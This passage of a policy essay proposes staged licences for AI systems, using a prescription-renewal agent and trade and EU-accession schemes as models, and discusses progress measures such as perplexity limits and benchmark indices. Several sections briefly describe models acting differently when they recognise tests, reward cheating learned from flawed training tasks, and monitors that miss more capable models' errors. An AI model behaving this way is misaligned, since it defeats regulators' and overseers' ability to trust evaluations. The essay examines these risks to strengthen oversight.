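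Physicians also disagree with one another. If two competent physicians reach different conclusions in 5% of cases, an AI system can hardly agree with them 98% of the time unless the reviewers are deferring to it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are supposed to publish the rate at which their AI and its reviewers disagree next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans. This comparison makes the AI's rate much easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which disagreements matter, so the renewal agent's milestones count harmful errors.

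The MHRA recommends thresholds that are both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable, and notes that a change can be one without the other. Across a million renewals, a fall in agreement from 99.0% to 98.8% would be easy to detect but might not affect anyone's health. A rise in harmful errors from 1 to 3 in 10,000 would be serious but far harder to detect.

#### Combining several measures

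A licence with several milestones needs a rule for combining them. Averaging them would let the agent make up for missed pregnancies with quick service. Saparning instead requires a deployment to reach the threshold on all five of his scores, which cover risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. His scheme reduces a lot of judgement to five numbers between 0 and 100, but the combining rule is sound for anything that could seriously injure a patient.

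Some measures should not count toward promotion. One is the share of renewal requests that the AI approves, which is among Doctronic's benchmarks. The share is worth knowing because a very low one would suggest that the service is useless. But a company that advances by approving more requests has a reason to refer fewer doubtful cases to physicians. Utah's office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. To be consistent with that aim, the office should require the company to report its approval share but set no pass mark for it.

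### A safety case as the application

A developer could apply for the licence with a completed checklist, a folder of test results or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To make one, the developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and supports each one with evidence. The developer also has to state the assumptions the argument depends on.

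For the renewal agent in stage 1, the main claim might be that patients are at no greater risk than under ordinary renewals. One supporting claim would be that the agent makes harmful errors in at most a certain share of cases, based on tests on past prescriptions. Another would be that physicians catch most of the remaining errors, based on trials with planted mistakes. A third would be that the developer can switch the agent off and pass its patients to physicians within a day, as shown by a drill. In stage 3, physicians see only a sample of cases, so the second supporting claim largely no longer holds and the main claim depends almost entirely on the first. A reviewer can see this more easily from the structure of the argument than from a folder of results, in which the same test report appears at every stage.

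Utah uses long proposals and scoring rubrics. An applicant first submits 2–10 pages, then typically 20–50 pages on the product, its risks and the plan for monitoring it. The applicant then provides a demonstration version that officials can test and try to break. The rubrics make it easier to compare applicants and notice omissions. The office generally accepts concrete commitments to add features or safeguards later, where it considers this appropriate. In a safety case, such a commitment would appear as a claim without evidence, and the regulator could turn it into a milestone.

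Safety cases have failed badly when the people writing them already believed the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An AI developer that has spent years on its product could make the same mistake. The regulator can ask an evaluator (a person or body other than the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's evidence) to write the strongest argument it can that the system is unsafe, and require the developer to answer it.

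### The deadline and what happens when it passes

A deadline keeps a developer from staying too long at a profitable stage, but a very short one may lead it to rush patients through. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase seven months into a partnership with an initial term of only 12 months. The company could request one extension of up to 12 months under its signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's current guidance allows up to two extensions, neither automatic.

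A licence that expires automatically must leave regulators enough time to decide properly whether to renew it. Utah's companies report on the year by the end of the eleventh month and include any request for an extension, which leaves officials about a month to check a year's results. A longer gap would be better if officials want an outside evaluator to examine the data. The licence terms could also pause expiry while the regulator decides, so that the developer doesn't lose its licence because officials were slow.

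A separate deadline for each stage is more useful than one for the whole licence because it exposes a stalled developer earlier. If a system hasn't met a stage's criteria by the deadline, the regulator could end the licence, return the system to the previous stage or allow one repeat. A repeat is reasonable when the developer has found and corrected the cause of the errors. Unlimited repeats would let a poor system eventually pass by luck.

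Expiry also affects people in the middle of treatment. Each renewal provides a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, so the renewal agent's patients would have some days or weeks of tablets left. The licence can require the agent to stop taking new requests on the expiry date and the developer's physicians to transfer patients to other care before their tablets run out.

### Which changes need new approval

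The strictest rule would restart a stage after every update. A developer would then either leave known mistakes uncorrected or never finish the stage. The most lenient rule would let all earlier evidence count for every later version, however much the system had changed.

Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan, each update passes the plan's tests, and the device keeps its intended use.

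This works best for changes that the developer can foresee, such as retraining on data from another hospital. It works poorly when the developer replaces the underlying language model, because the new model may behave differently in ways that existing tests don't cover. The MHRA concluded from the Airlock that British manufacturers need guidance on what a plan may include and on when a change is significant. If the renewal agent runs on another company's model, the licence should also forbid that company from updating the model without notice, because otherwise the developer may not know that its product has changed.

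The renewal agent's developer might correct spelling and layout without prior approval and report the changes afterwards. It could update the table of drug interactions under a plan approved in advance. New drugs, looser rules for referring a patient to a physician, and a new underlying model would each need fresh approval. So would the kind of tuning Doctronic has discussed to make its system less cautious.

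To decide how much old evidence still counts, the developer could run the old and new versions on several thousand stored cases and have physicians judge every case where the two differ. If the differences are few and harmless, the earlier renewals continue to count. But in a stored case, no patient is available to answer a question that only the new version asks, so a change to the interview needs some new cases under full review.

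The regulator will want to change terms as well. In May 2026 Utah's office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list, and it has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in headache medicines. It also proposed that Doctronic's first renewal of certain blood thinners be limited to 30 days, with a physician visit at around day 90. A licence should let the regulator tighten terms immediately when clinicians identify dangers like these, but require evidence before loosening them.

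### Reports, immediate stops and liability

Doctronic reports to Utah every month on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of those decisions physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The signed agreement sets no separate time limit for reporting an injury, so officials might not learn of one for weeks. For its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. California gives developers of driverless cars ten days to report a collision during testing.

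The MHRA found that controlled testing alone doesn't reproduce real-world performance well enough. It wants developers to design pre-market tests around realistic conditions and to specify later monitoring from the start. A developer that decides what to record only after stage 1 has begun may have no record of the version number or the patient's answers for the first thousand cases. Developers should also start collecting evidence of benefit early. Three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Putting safety first is understandable, but a regulator needs evidence of both benefits and risks to decide whether patients should bear the risk of the next stage.

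A regulator can decide case by case whether to stop use, or it can write automatic triggers into the licence. Utah kept its discretion over Doctronic. When the medical board asked for suspension in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. Discretion lets officials consider such circumstances, but it protects patients only if officials are willing to use it. In the newer pilots, the events that a company must report within 24 hours also trigger an immediate return to full physician review. If the developer has enough physicians on call, this is easier to carry out than a shutdown because patients keep their service. The main task in drafting is to make the first response automatic.

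Triggers based on sudden events won't detect harm that builds up slowly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The licence has to prevent such harm by limiting consecutive renewals and requiring regular visits to a physician.

The terms should also settle who pays for harm. Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 Utah's office proposed deleting the first provision and exempting the pilot's renewal decisions from the second. The office now reports that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry suitable insurance or insure themselves. These requirements protect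 patients and give the developer a financial reason to avoid errors that the milestones fail to capture.

### A specimen licence

The renewal agent's licence might look like the one below. A harmful error is a renewal that the agent would have sent and that independent physicians, after reviewing the patient's full record, judge likely to injure the patient. Errors that a physician catches also count, because otherwise stage 1 would measure the physicians' skill.

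The milestones become stricter as physicians review less. If the agent only just meets the first one, the 20,000 renewals of stage 2 could contain up to about 20 harmful errors, all reaching the pharmacy before a physician sees them. Review within a day should catch many of these before the patient takes much of the new supply, since people usually renew before they run out. If the agent only just meets the second milestone, there could be up to about 50 harmful errors per 100,000 renewals, and physicians will check only some of the renewals, so stage 3 has a weekly cap. Before fixing the volumes, the regulator should work out statistically whether each stage supplies enough cases to prove that the agent has met the milestone.

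| Term | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20,000 renewals | 20,000 further renewals | Weekly cap set by the regulator |
| Physician review | Every renewal before issue | Every renewal within a day of issue | Random sample, with its size fixed in advance |
| Milestone | At most 10 harmful errors in 10,000, with 95% confidence | At most 5 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | Final criterion: at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
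| Deadline | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months, after which the licence expires |
| If the developer succeeds | The regulator decides whether to open stage 2 | The regulator decides whether to open stage 3 | The developer may apply for full approval |
| If it misses the milestone or deadline | One repeat with a corrected system, then the licence ends | Return to stage 1 once, then the licence ends | New requests stop and physicians take over the patients |

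The remaining terms apply at every stage:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Licensed system | One version of the model, with its intake questions, data sources, tools, safeguards and drug list |
| Permitted use | Renewals for stable adults in one state; no new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Checks on reviewers | Planted errors in the review queue; the stage pauses if physicians miss too many |
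| Changes | Minor corrections reported afterwards; planned updates under an approved plan; new drugs, looser referral rules or a new underlying model only with fresh approval |
| Reports | Monthly figures for each version and drug group; severe harm within 24 hours; public results before each new stage |
| Immediate response | Full physician review after severe harm; complete shutdown if the developer can't supply enough physicians or the safeguards fail |
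| Liability | No waiver of patients' claims; insurance in place before the first renewal |

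## How progress is judged for institutions, and what differs for learned systems

For decades, governments have granted access, mostly to other governments, based on their judgment of the recipient's progress. A country that wants to trade duty-free or join the European Union can rarely finish reforming its courts before it applies, so the other side may grant some benefits while the reforms are under way. The record of these schemes is useful for judging a company that builds AI, but much less useful for judging the AI itself.

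### "Continual progress" in American trade law

The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), which became law in 2000, gives eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa duty-free access to the American market for more than 1,800 products. The statute lets the President admit a country that "has established, or is making continual progress toward establishing" certain institutions, including a market economy that protects private property, the rule of law, political pluralism and the right to a fair trial. But a government that commits gross violations of human rights is ineligible even if its courts are improving.

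The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reviews countries' eligibility every year. A subcommittee of trade officials invites written comments and holds a public hearing before making its recommendations, according to USTR's *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning the Annual Review*. AGOA.info's *Eligibility Process and Economic Development in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes how officials from several agencies discuss each country's progress and try to agree on a list. The President decides which countries qualify for the next calendar year. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that since 2015 the government has also been able to review a country between annual reviews.

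Countries do lose access, and some regain it. In October 2023 President Biden told Congress that he would remove the Central African Republic, Gabon, Niger and Uganda (White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023). He found that the Central African Republic's government had grossly violated human rights and also failed the test of continual progress. The four countries had about two months before their benefits ended. In the same round Biden readmitted Mauritania, which had lost its benefits in 2019 over workers' rights. USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Katherine Tai on the African Growth and Opportunity Act* (2023) cites Mauritania's progress and its government's willingness to keep working with the United States. Gabon has since regained eligibility.

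AGOA's standard of progress, though, has gaps that an AI licence shouldn't copy. "Continual progress" sets no rate, deadline or endpoint. A country that completes every reform gets the same trade benefits as one that is merely improving. Access is nearly all or nothing, so officials who notice a moderate decline have to choose between a severe penalty and none.

In a rare exception, the United States suspended Rwanda's benefits for clothing alone in 2018, because Rwanda had raised tariffs on used clothes from America (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That dispute had little to do with whether Rwanda's institutions were improving. In the 2026 review, President Trump ended eligibility for Rwanda and South Africa from 2027, which leaves 31 of 49 countries in the programme. The grounds in the Congressional Research Service's *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA)* include the rule of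 law and workers' rights, but also threats to US national security and foreign policy interests. People outside the government can't tell how much of a decision based on so many grounds reflects progress.

Countries can also lose access through no fault of their own. The whole programme lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it retroactively in February 2026, but only until the end of the year. In September Trump signed an extension to 31 December 2028. Addis Standard's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026) reported that the bill made no substantive policy changes. Witney Schneidman, a former State Department official, told Semafor in *Deal on US and Africa trade relationship is tentative at best* that firms are unlikely to make long-term commitments without more certainty. An AI developer would likewise hesitate to pay for a two-year safety trial if the licensing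 programme might lapse halfway through.

### Ratings and stages in EU accession

The European Union judges candidates for membership in far more detail. It divides its law into 35 chapters, on subjects from food safety to the judiciary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports every year on how well prepared each candidate is, and rates most chapters on a five-point scale from "early stage" to "well advanced". Candidates must also meet benchmarks, which are specific reforms such as amending a constitution to protect judges from political influence. The member states then decide unanimously whether to open or close each part of the negotiations.

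Joining the EU can take a very long time. By 2021, Montenegro had provisionally closed three negotiating chapters after starting talks in 2012, and Serbia had provisionally closed two after starting in 2014. Most benefits of membership come only at the end, so a government that carries out a painful reform may leave office long before its voters gain anything from it.

*A Template for Staged Accession to the EU* (Emerson, Lazarević and colleagues, 2021) proposed granting the benefits of EU membership in four stages. The scheme would convert the European Commission's verbal ratings into numbers and average them within groups of related chapters. The team, from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade, revised the scheme in *Template 2.0 for Staged Accession to the EU* (Mihajlović, Blockmans and colleagues, 2023).

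| Stage | Ratings required | Share of a member's funding, 2021 | Share of a member's funding, 2023 | Part in EU decisions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average of at least 3 in each group | 50% | 40% | Observer at some meetings |
| 2 | Average of at least 4 | 75% | 60% | May speak but not vote |
| 3 (new member) | Mainly 5 | 100% | 100% | Votes but has no veto |
| 4 (conventional member) | All requirements met | 100% | 100% | Full rights |

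The funding shares fell because critics feared that a country might settle at stage 2. Unlike candidates, members pay into the EU budget. On the 2023 figures, the six Western Balkan candidates and potential candidates would together receive about €5.07 billion a year as members and pay in about €1.3 billion, leaving €3.76 billion. At stage 2 they would have received three-quarters of the €5.07 billion, or €3.80 billion, which is slightly more than full membership would leave them, without having to make the last and hardest reforms. The renewal agent's developer could also be tempted to stop short of full approval if it brought a new cost, such as more expensive insurance, but few new customers.

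The revision also requires each chapter on "fundamentals", such as the judiciary, to reach the necessary rating on its own, because an average alone would have let a country offset weak courts with strong economic policies. None of the six countries qualified even for stage 1 when Mihajlović and colleagues did the calculation.

Both versions let the EU withdraw benefits. In the 2021 version, conventional members could vote by a qualified majority to reduce a country's funding and participation if its ratings fell well below the norm. But Mihajlović and colleagues concede that the EU has rarely used its existing powers of reversal. The Commission has been reluctant to propose such measures, and even to acknowledge in its reports that a country is going backwards. Reversal also becomes much harder once a country is a member. The EU can't expel members, and suspending a member's voting rights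 requires a unanimous finding by the others. By 2021 Poland and Hungary had each said they would block such a finding against the other.

The EU has since adopted a modest form of the idea, giving candidate countries some access to the single market and extra money before membership. Emerson and Blockmans, who helped write the original proposal, complain in *How to Radically Simplify and Streamline the EU Enlargement Process* (2025) that this version adds a layer of bureaucracy without directly advancing accession. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by creating intermediate permissions whose conditions have little to do with the final criterion.

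### Reforms that change the form but not the function

Even a detailed rating can reward the wrong thing. Between 2014 and 2020, the EU set aside about €700 million to support the rule of law in the six Western Balkan countries. *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*, a 2022 report by the European Court of Auditors, found that ten of 13 completed projects had delivered all or most of their planned outputs, typically things like training courses, workshops and expert advice on new laws. Only five had clearly brought about the change these outputs were meant to produce, though three more were on course to do so. Overall, the auditors found technical improvements but little effect on fundamental problems such as political interference in the courts.

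One EU project helped 30 Serbian courts cut their backlog from about 1.4 million cases to 571,000, a real benefit to people waiting for a judgment. Over the same years, Serbia kept postponing constitutional changes meant to make judges more independent, and some judges asked not to hear cases involving local politicians because of pressure on themselves and their families. In Albania, a programme to vet more than 800 judges slowed the courts down and the backlog grew, yet the country made more progress on judicial independence than any of the other five countries. A regulator that used the backlog as its milestone would have promoted Serbia instead of Albania.

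The auditors blame much of the disappointing result on a lack of political will in the region, but also fault the Commission for not consistently making funding depend on reform. Governments did respond when the EU withheld something they wanted. In 2020 the Commission judged Serbia's overall progress sufficiently balanced, but the member states disagreed and declined to open new chapters. Serbia's president and government then took up the matter with EU officials. The auditors recommend setting final impact indicators, including for judicial independence, and milestones toward them.

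Many development programmes have had a similar problem. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call it isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations. An organisation copies the outward form of a successful one, such as its laws, departments or computer systems, without acquiring the ability to do the work. In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse that was used only twice in its first year, while the country's backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of rural teachers in the states they surveyed were absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that expanded school budgets and hired and trained teachers. When the researchers returned in 2008, more children were enrolled and many school buildings had improved, but their preliminary figure for absent teachers was still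 48%.

This can happen without anyone lying. Pritchett and colleagues argue that an organisation can keep its supporters either by getting results or by adopting what experts call best practice. Adopting best practice is usually easier, and donors reward it. Donors may then give the new organisation work it can't yet do, which undermines any ability it was beginning to develop.

Real progress can also be too slow to matter. Pritchett and colleagues used three ratings of how well governments function to calculate the fastest average pace at which each country could have improved since independence. At that pace, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average to reach Singapore's level. The extrapolation is crude, but it shows that a country could make "continual progress" every year and still be centuries from having a capable state.

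### How a learned system differs from an institution

An AI developer is an institution and can imitate safety in the same way, for example by setting up a safety committee that has never delayed a release or an incident form that nobody reads. The renewal agent is a learned system, and several assumptions behind a yearly progress report don't hold for it.

| | A country's courts | The renewal agent |
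|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Most judges, laws and habits survive from one year to the next | A new version may have a different underlying model |
| Speed of change | Usually years | Hours, for every copy at once |
| Reversibility | Dismissed judges move on, and public trust returns slowly | Exact, if the developer has kept the old version and its settings |
| Repeatable testing | Each case comes up once, before particular people | Testers can run one case thousands of times |
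| Internal workings | Outsiders can read laws and budgets and question staff, but private pressure stays hidden | The developer can read every number in the model, but can't say what most of them do |
| Record of conduct | Long and patchy, but still relevant | Potentially complete, but tied to the version that produced it |
| Ways of looking better than it is | New laws and buildings; careful preparation for inspectors | Training that fits known tests; different behaviour when the model recognises a test |

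The agent in its present state is much easier to examine than a court. To find out whether politicians influence a court, an observer has to compare different trials and guess which differences mattered. A tester can give the agent the same patient twice and change only one fact, such as whether she has started taking ibuprofen. If the agent makes the same decision and gives the same explanation, it has probably ignored the ibuprofen, however thorough the explanation sounds.

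Repetition also reveals occasional errors. If the agent wrongly renews a particular patient's prescription in 2% of runs because its output varies slightly between runs, a single run will probably miss the error. In 200 independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A judge can't be tested this way, because they would remember the earlier hearings of the same trial. However, repeated runs only cover the cases that testers think of, so they can't replace a broad sample of patients.

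The agent's progress is harder to judge than its present state. Serbia's ratings this year are a fair guide to next year's because the country will have mostly the same judges and officials. By contrast, a new version of the renewal agent may share little with earlier ones if the developer builds it on a new underlying model. Suppose three successive versions make 12, 8 and 5 harmful errors per 10,000 renewals. A fourth version built on a new model could just as well make 15 as the 3 projected from the trend. The trend is some evidence that the developer is good at finding and correcting errors, but the fourth version still has to be tested.

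Good test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. Institutions also behave better when they expect visitors, but a school that is missing half its teachers can't easily produce them for an inspector. A model can easily act differently in a test, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Test scores can also mislead when the model can't recognise a test. If the developer corrects each failure on a known set of 500 invented patients, the score on those patients will rise even if the agent handles new patients no better.

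### The developer's progress and the model's

A licence for an AI system therefore involves two judgements, one about the developer's practices and one about the model's behaviour. The developer's practices affect how far the regulator can trust the developer's evidence, how quickly the developer will notice harm and how well it is likely to handle the next version. The experience with countries is directly useful for judging these practices. An auditor should look for cases where a safety practice changed a decision, such as a release that the safety committee stopped. The model's behaviour determines how dangerous the system is to patients now, and the regulator has to test that behaviour in each version.

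A developer's safety practices can improve while its system becomes less safe. Suppose the renewal agent is in stage 2 of its licence, where it must show at most 5 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals, and the current version makes about 4. Over six months the developer appoints a head of safety who can block releases, starts recording near misses and gives outside physicians access to patients' full records. It then asks to replace the underlying model with a newer one that conducts better interviews and gives clearer explanations. But the new model is also more likely to accept patients' claims that their kidneys are fine, and it makes about 9 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals.

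In a small trial of the new version, physicians find more errors than before. The developer could reasonably suspect that they are just looking harder, since they now have the full records. With a court, this doubt might never be resolved, but the developer still has the old version and can run both on 100,000 stored requests, with the same physicians judging both. They find 70 harmful errors that only the new version makes and 20 that only the old version makes. The new version is therefore worse, by 50 harmful errors in 100,000 requests, or 5 in 10,000.

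The developer and the model should have to pass separately, as with the fundamentals in EU accession. The regulator would therefore refuse the new model and let the old one continue in stage 2. The developer's better practices would still give the regulator more reason to trust the developer with a second attempt.

The opposite case, in which the model improves while the developer dismisses half of its safety staff, is easier to overlook because the monthly figures will look excellent. Patients are safer today, but the developer is less likely to notice when an update goes wrong. The regulator could let the current version keep its access but require fresh approval for any change until the developer has rebuilt the team.

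## Choosing what to measure as progress

At the end of a stage, a developer may report that it has spent more on safety, that its model can do more, that its monitors catch more mistakes, or that fewer patients have come to harm. Companies describe all of these as progress, but a regulator learns something different from each.

Measures of effort count the money, staff or computing power that a developer puts into safety, which can show that the developer is trying. Measures of capability show what a system can do, including the damage it could do if it went wrong. Measures of safeguard performance cover how often a system misbehaves in tests and how much of that misbehaviour its overseers catch. Measures of harm in use count the people a system has hurt.

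Regulators care about harm, but data on harm arrives late. This delay is tolerable for the renewal agent, because the licence caps how many patients a bad version can reach. But a frontier model could contribute to a pandemic, and regulators should not wait for that to happen before deciding whether the model is safe. They therefore also need surrogate measures, which they can take now and use as stand-ins for harm.

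### Safeguards have to keep up with capability

A system can become more dangerous even as its safety score improves. Suppose the renewal agent makes 8 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals, and an automated monitor catches 80% of them. That leaves 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 uncaught errors. The developer then switches to a more capable model that makes 6 harmful errors. The developer also improves the monitor, which catches 90% of a standard set of planted errors, up from 80%.

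Both scores have improved, but the new model gives better explanations, so its mistakes look more reasonable and the monitor catches only 60% of them. Now 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 errors get through, 50% more than before. The standard set contained the kind of mistakes the old model made, so the developer would have noticed the problem only by testing the monitor on the new model's own errors.

More capable systems also tend to get harder jobs. If the agent does well at renewing prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, somebody will propose letting it renew blood thinners, where a mistake can be fatal. So a regulator needs a measure of capability mainly to work out how good the safeguards have to be. Some frontier developers already name capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

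### What a safety budget can establish

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three measurements of its own work: how much of its AI research Claude leads, how well the company monitors its AI agents, and how much computing power it uses for safety. The news site Infobae reported that safety work took 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The share was 12% for research done with the help of AI agents.

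It is hard to know whether 6% is a lot. Anthropic points out that safety research may need less computing power than training a frontier model. A single week may also be unrepresentative. And the share can fall while the amount of computing power used for safety grows. If a company triples its total computing power and cuts the safety share from 6% to 4%, it uses twice as much for safety as before.

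A company could also raise its safety share by relabelling work. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful, so the company could count it as either safety or capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for a proposed limit on computing power spent on improving AI. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the limit. A regulator using the safety share could adopt the same rule and count doubtful projects as capabilities work.

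Even an honestly reported figure shows only that the developer spent the resources, which could achieve as little as the Solomon Islands' modern courthouse did. Some minimum effort is still necessary, since two safety engineers can't investigate a hundred incidents a week, but effort shouldn't count as a milestone.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Developers build a large language model in roughly two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well, such as solving problems or writing working code. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

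The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these numbers:

(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.1) / 4 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

Perplexity is e raised to this power, here about 3.2. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A better model would have given the right tokens higher probabilities and so had a lower loss. (Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.)

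In a November 2026 post published by OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that later steps mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, become less useful as models improve, whereas researchers have used perplexity since before GPT-3. He also gave OpenAI's own perplexity values, measured on text from its internal code. The percentages below are those values converted to the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

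| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

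Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other things, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set the next limit. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This works like a progress-based licence in which the safety test is due when models reach a set level of capability. But he named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

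Developers might reach the limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old pace but would take less than five months at the new one. A regulator that waited until a developer approached the limit to start designing its safety test would probably be too late.

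#### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Developers split text into tokens differently, so equally good models can have different losses per token. Suppose two models each give the word "prescription" a probability of 9%, which is a total loss of 2.4 nats. If one model reads the word as three tokens and the other as two, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.2. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference. Both models score about 0.29 bits per byte, because the word has 12 one-byte letters.

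The choice of text matters too, since a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation text, split into tokens the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to run this test. A regulator would need a test text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret from them all.

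### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks loss makes a poor limit because developers can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. He still called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's loss curve. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

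| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have had to wait, while the more capable o3, which scores 12 points higher, would have gone ahead. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

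Kaplan also expects developers to game a loss limit. A company could change its training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Or it could stop improving pretraining and do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. If a training task has a flaw that lets a model earn its reward by cheating, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

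Pachocki had already conceded part of this. His post lists four weaknesses of perplexity: it is hard to compare across developers, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses gains made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in ability. He also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so Kaplan's table is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but not against everything he suggested.

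They still differ over how much pretraining matters, and OpenAI's figures partly support each side. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from elsewhere. Loss has fallen steeply since then, and the results in mathematics came during the same period. But many other things were improving too, so the timing alone doesn't establish that lower loss caused them.

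A regulator could use both kinds of measure and review a model that crosses either limit. With limits at a loss of 0.89 and a score of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the score limit. The loss limit would sometimes delay a model that turned out to be unremarkable, but the regulator would get a warning after pretraining, before the developer had a finished product to defend.

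### How to combine many benchmarks into one score

Kaplan would add a score for the finished model to the loss figures. The usual candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside marks earned by guessing, a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

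score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

If two models have capabilities of 4 and 5, both score above 99% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, so their scores don't distinguish them. On a hard benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 4.5, they score 18% and 82%. In practice, statisticians start with the scores and estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on.

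GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and companies then stopped reporting their results. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A licence that named MMLU as its measure would have been useless within a few years, whereas the index can add new tests as old ones become too easy.

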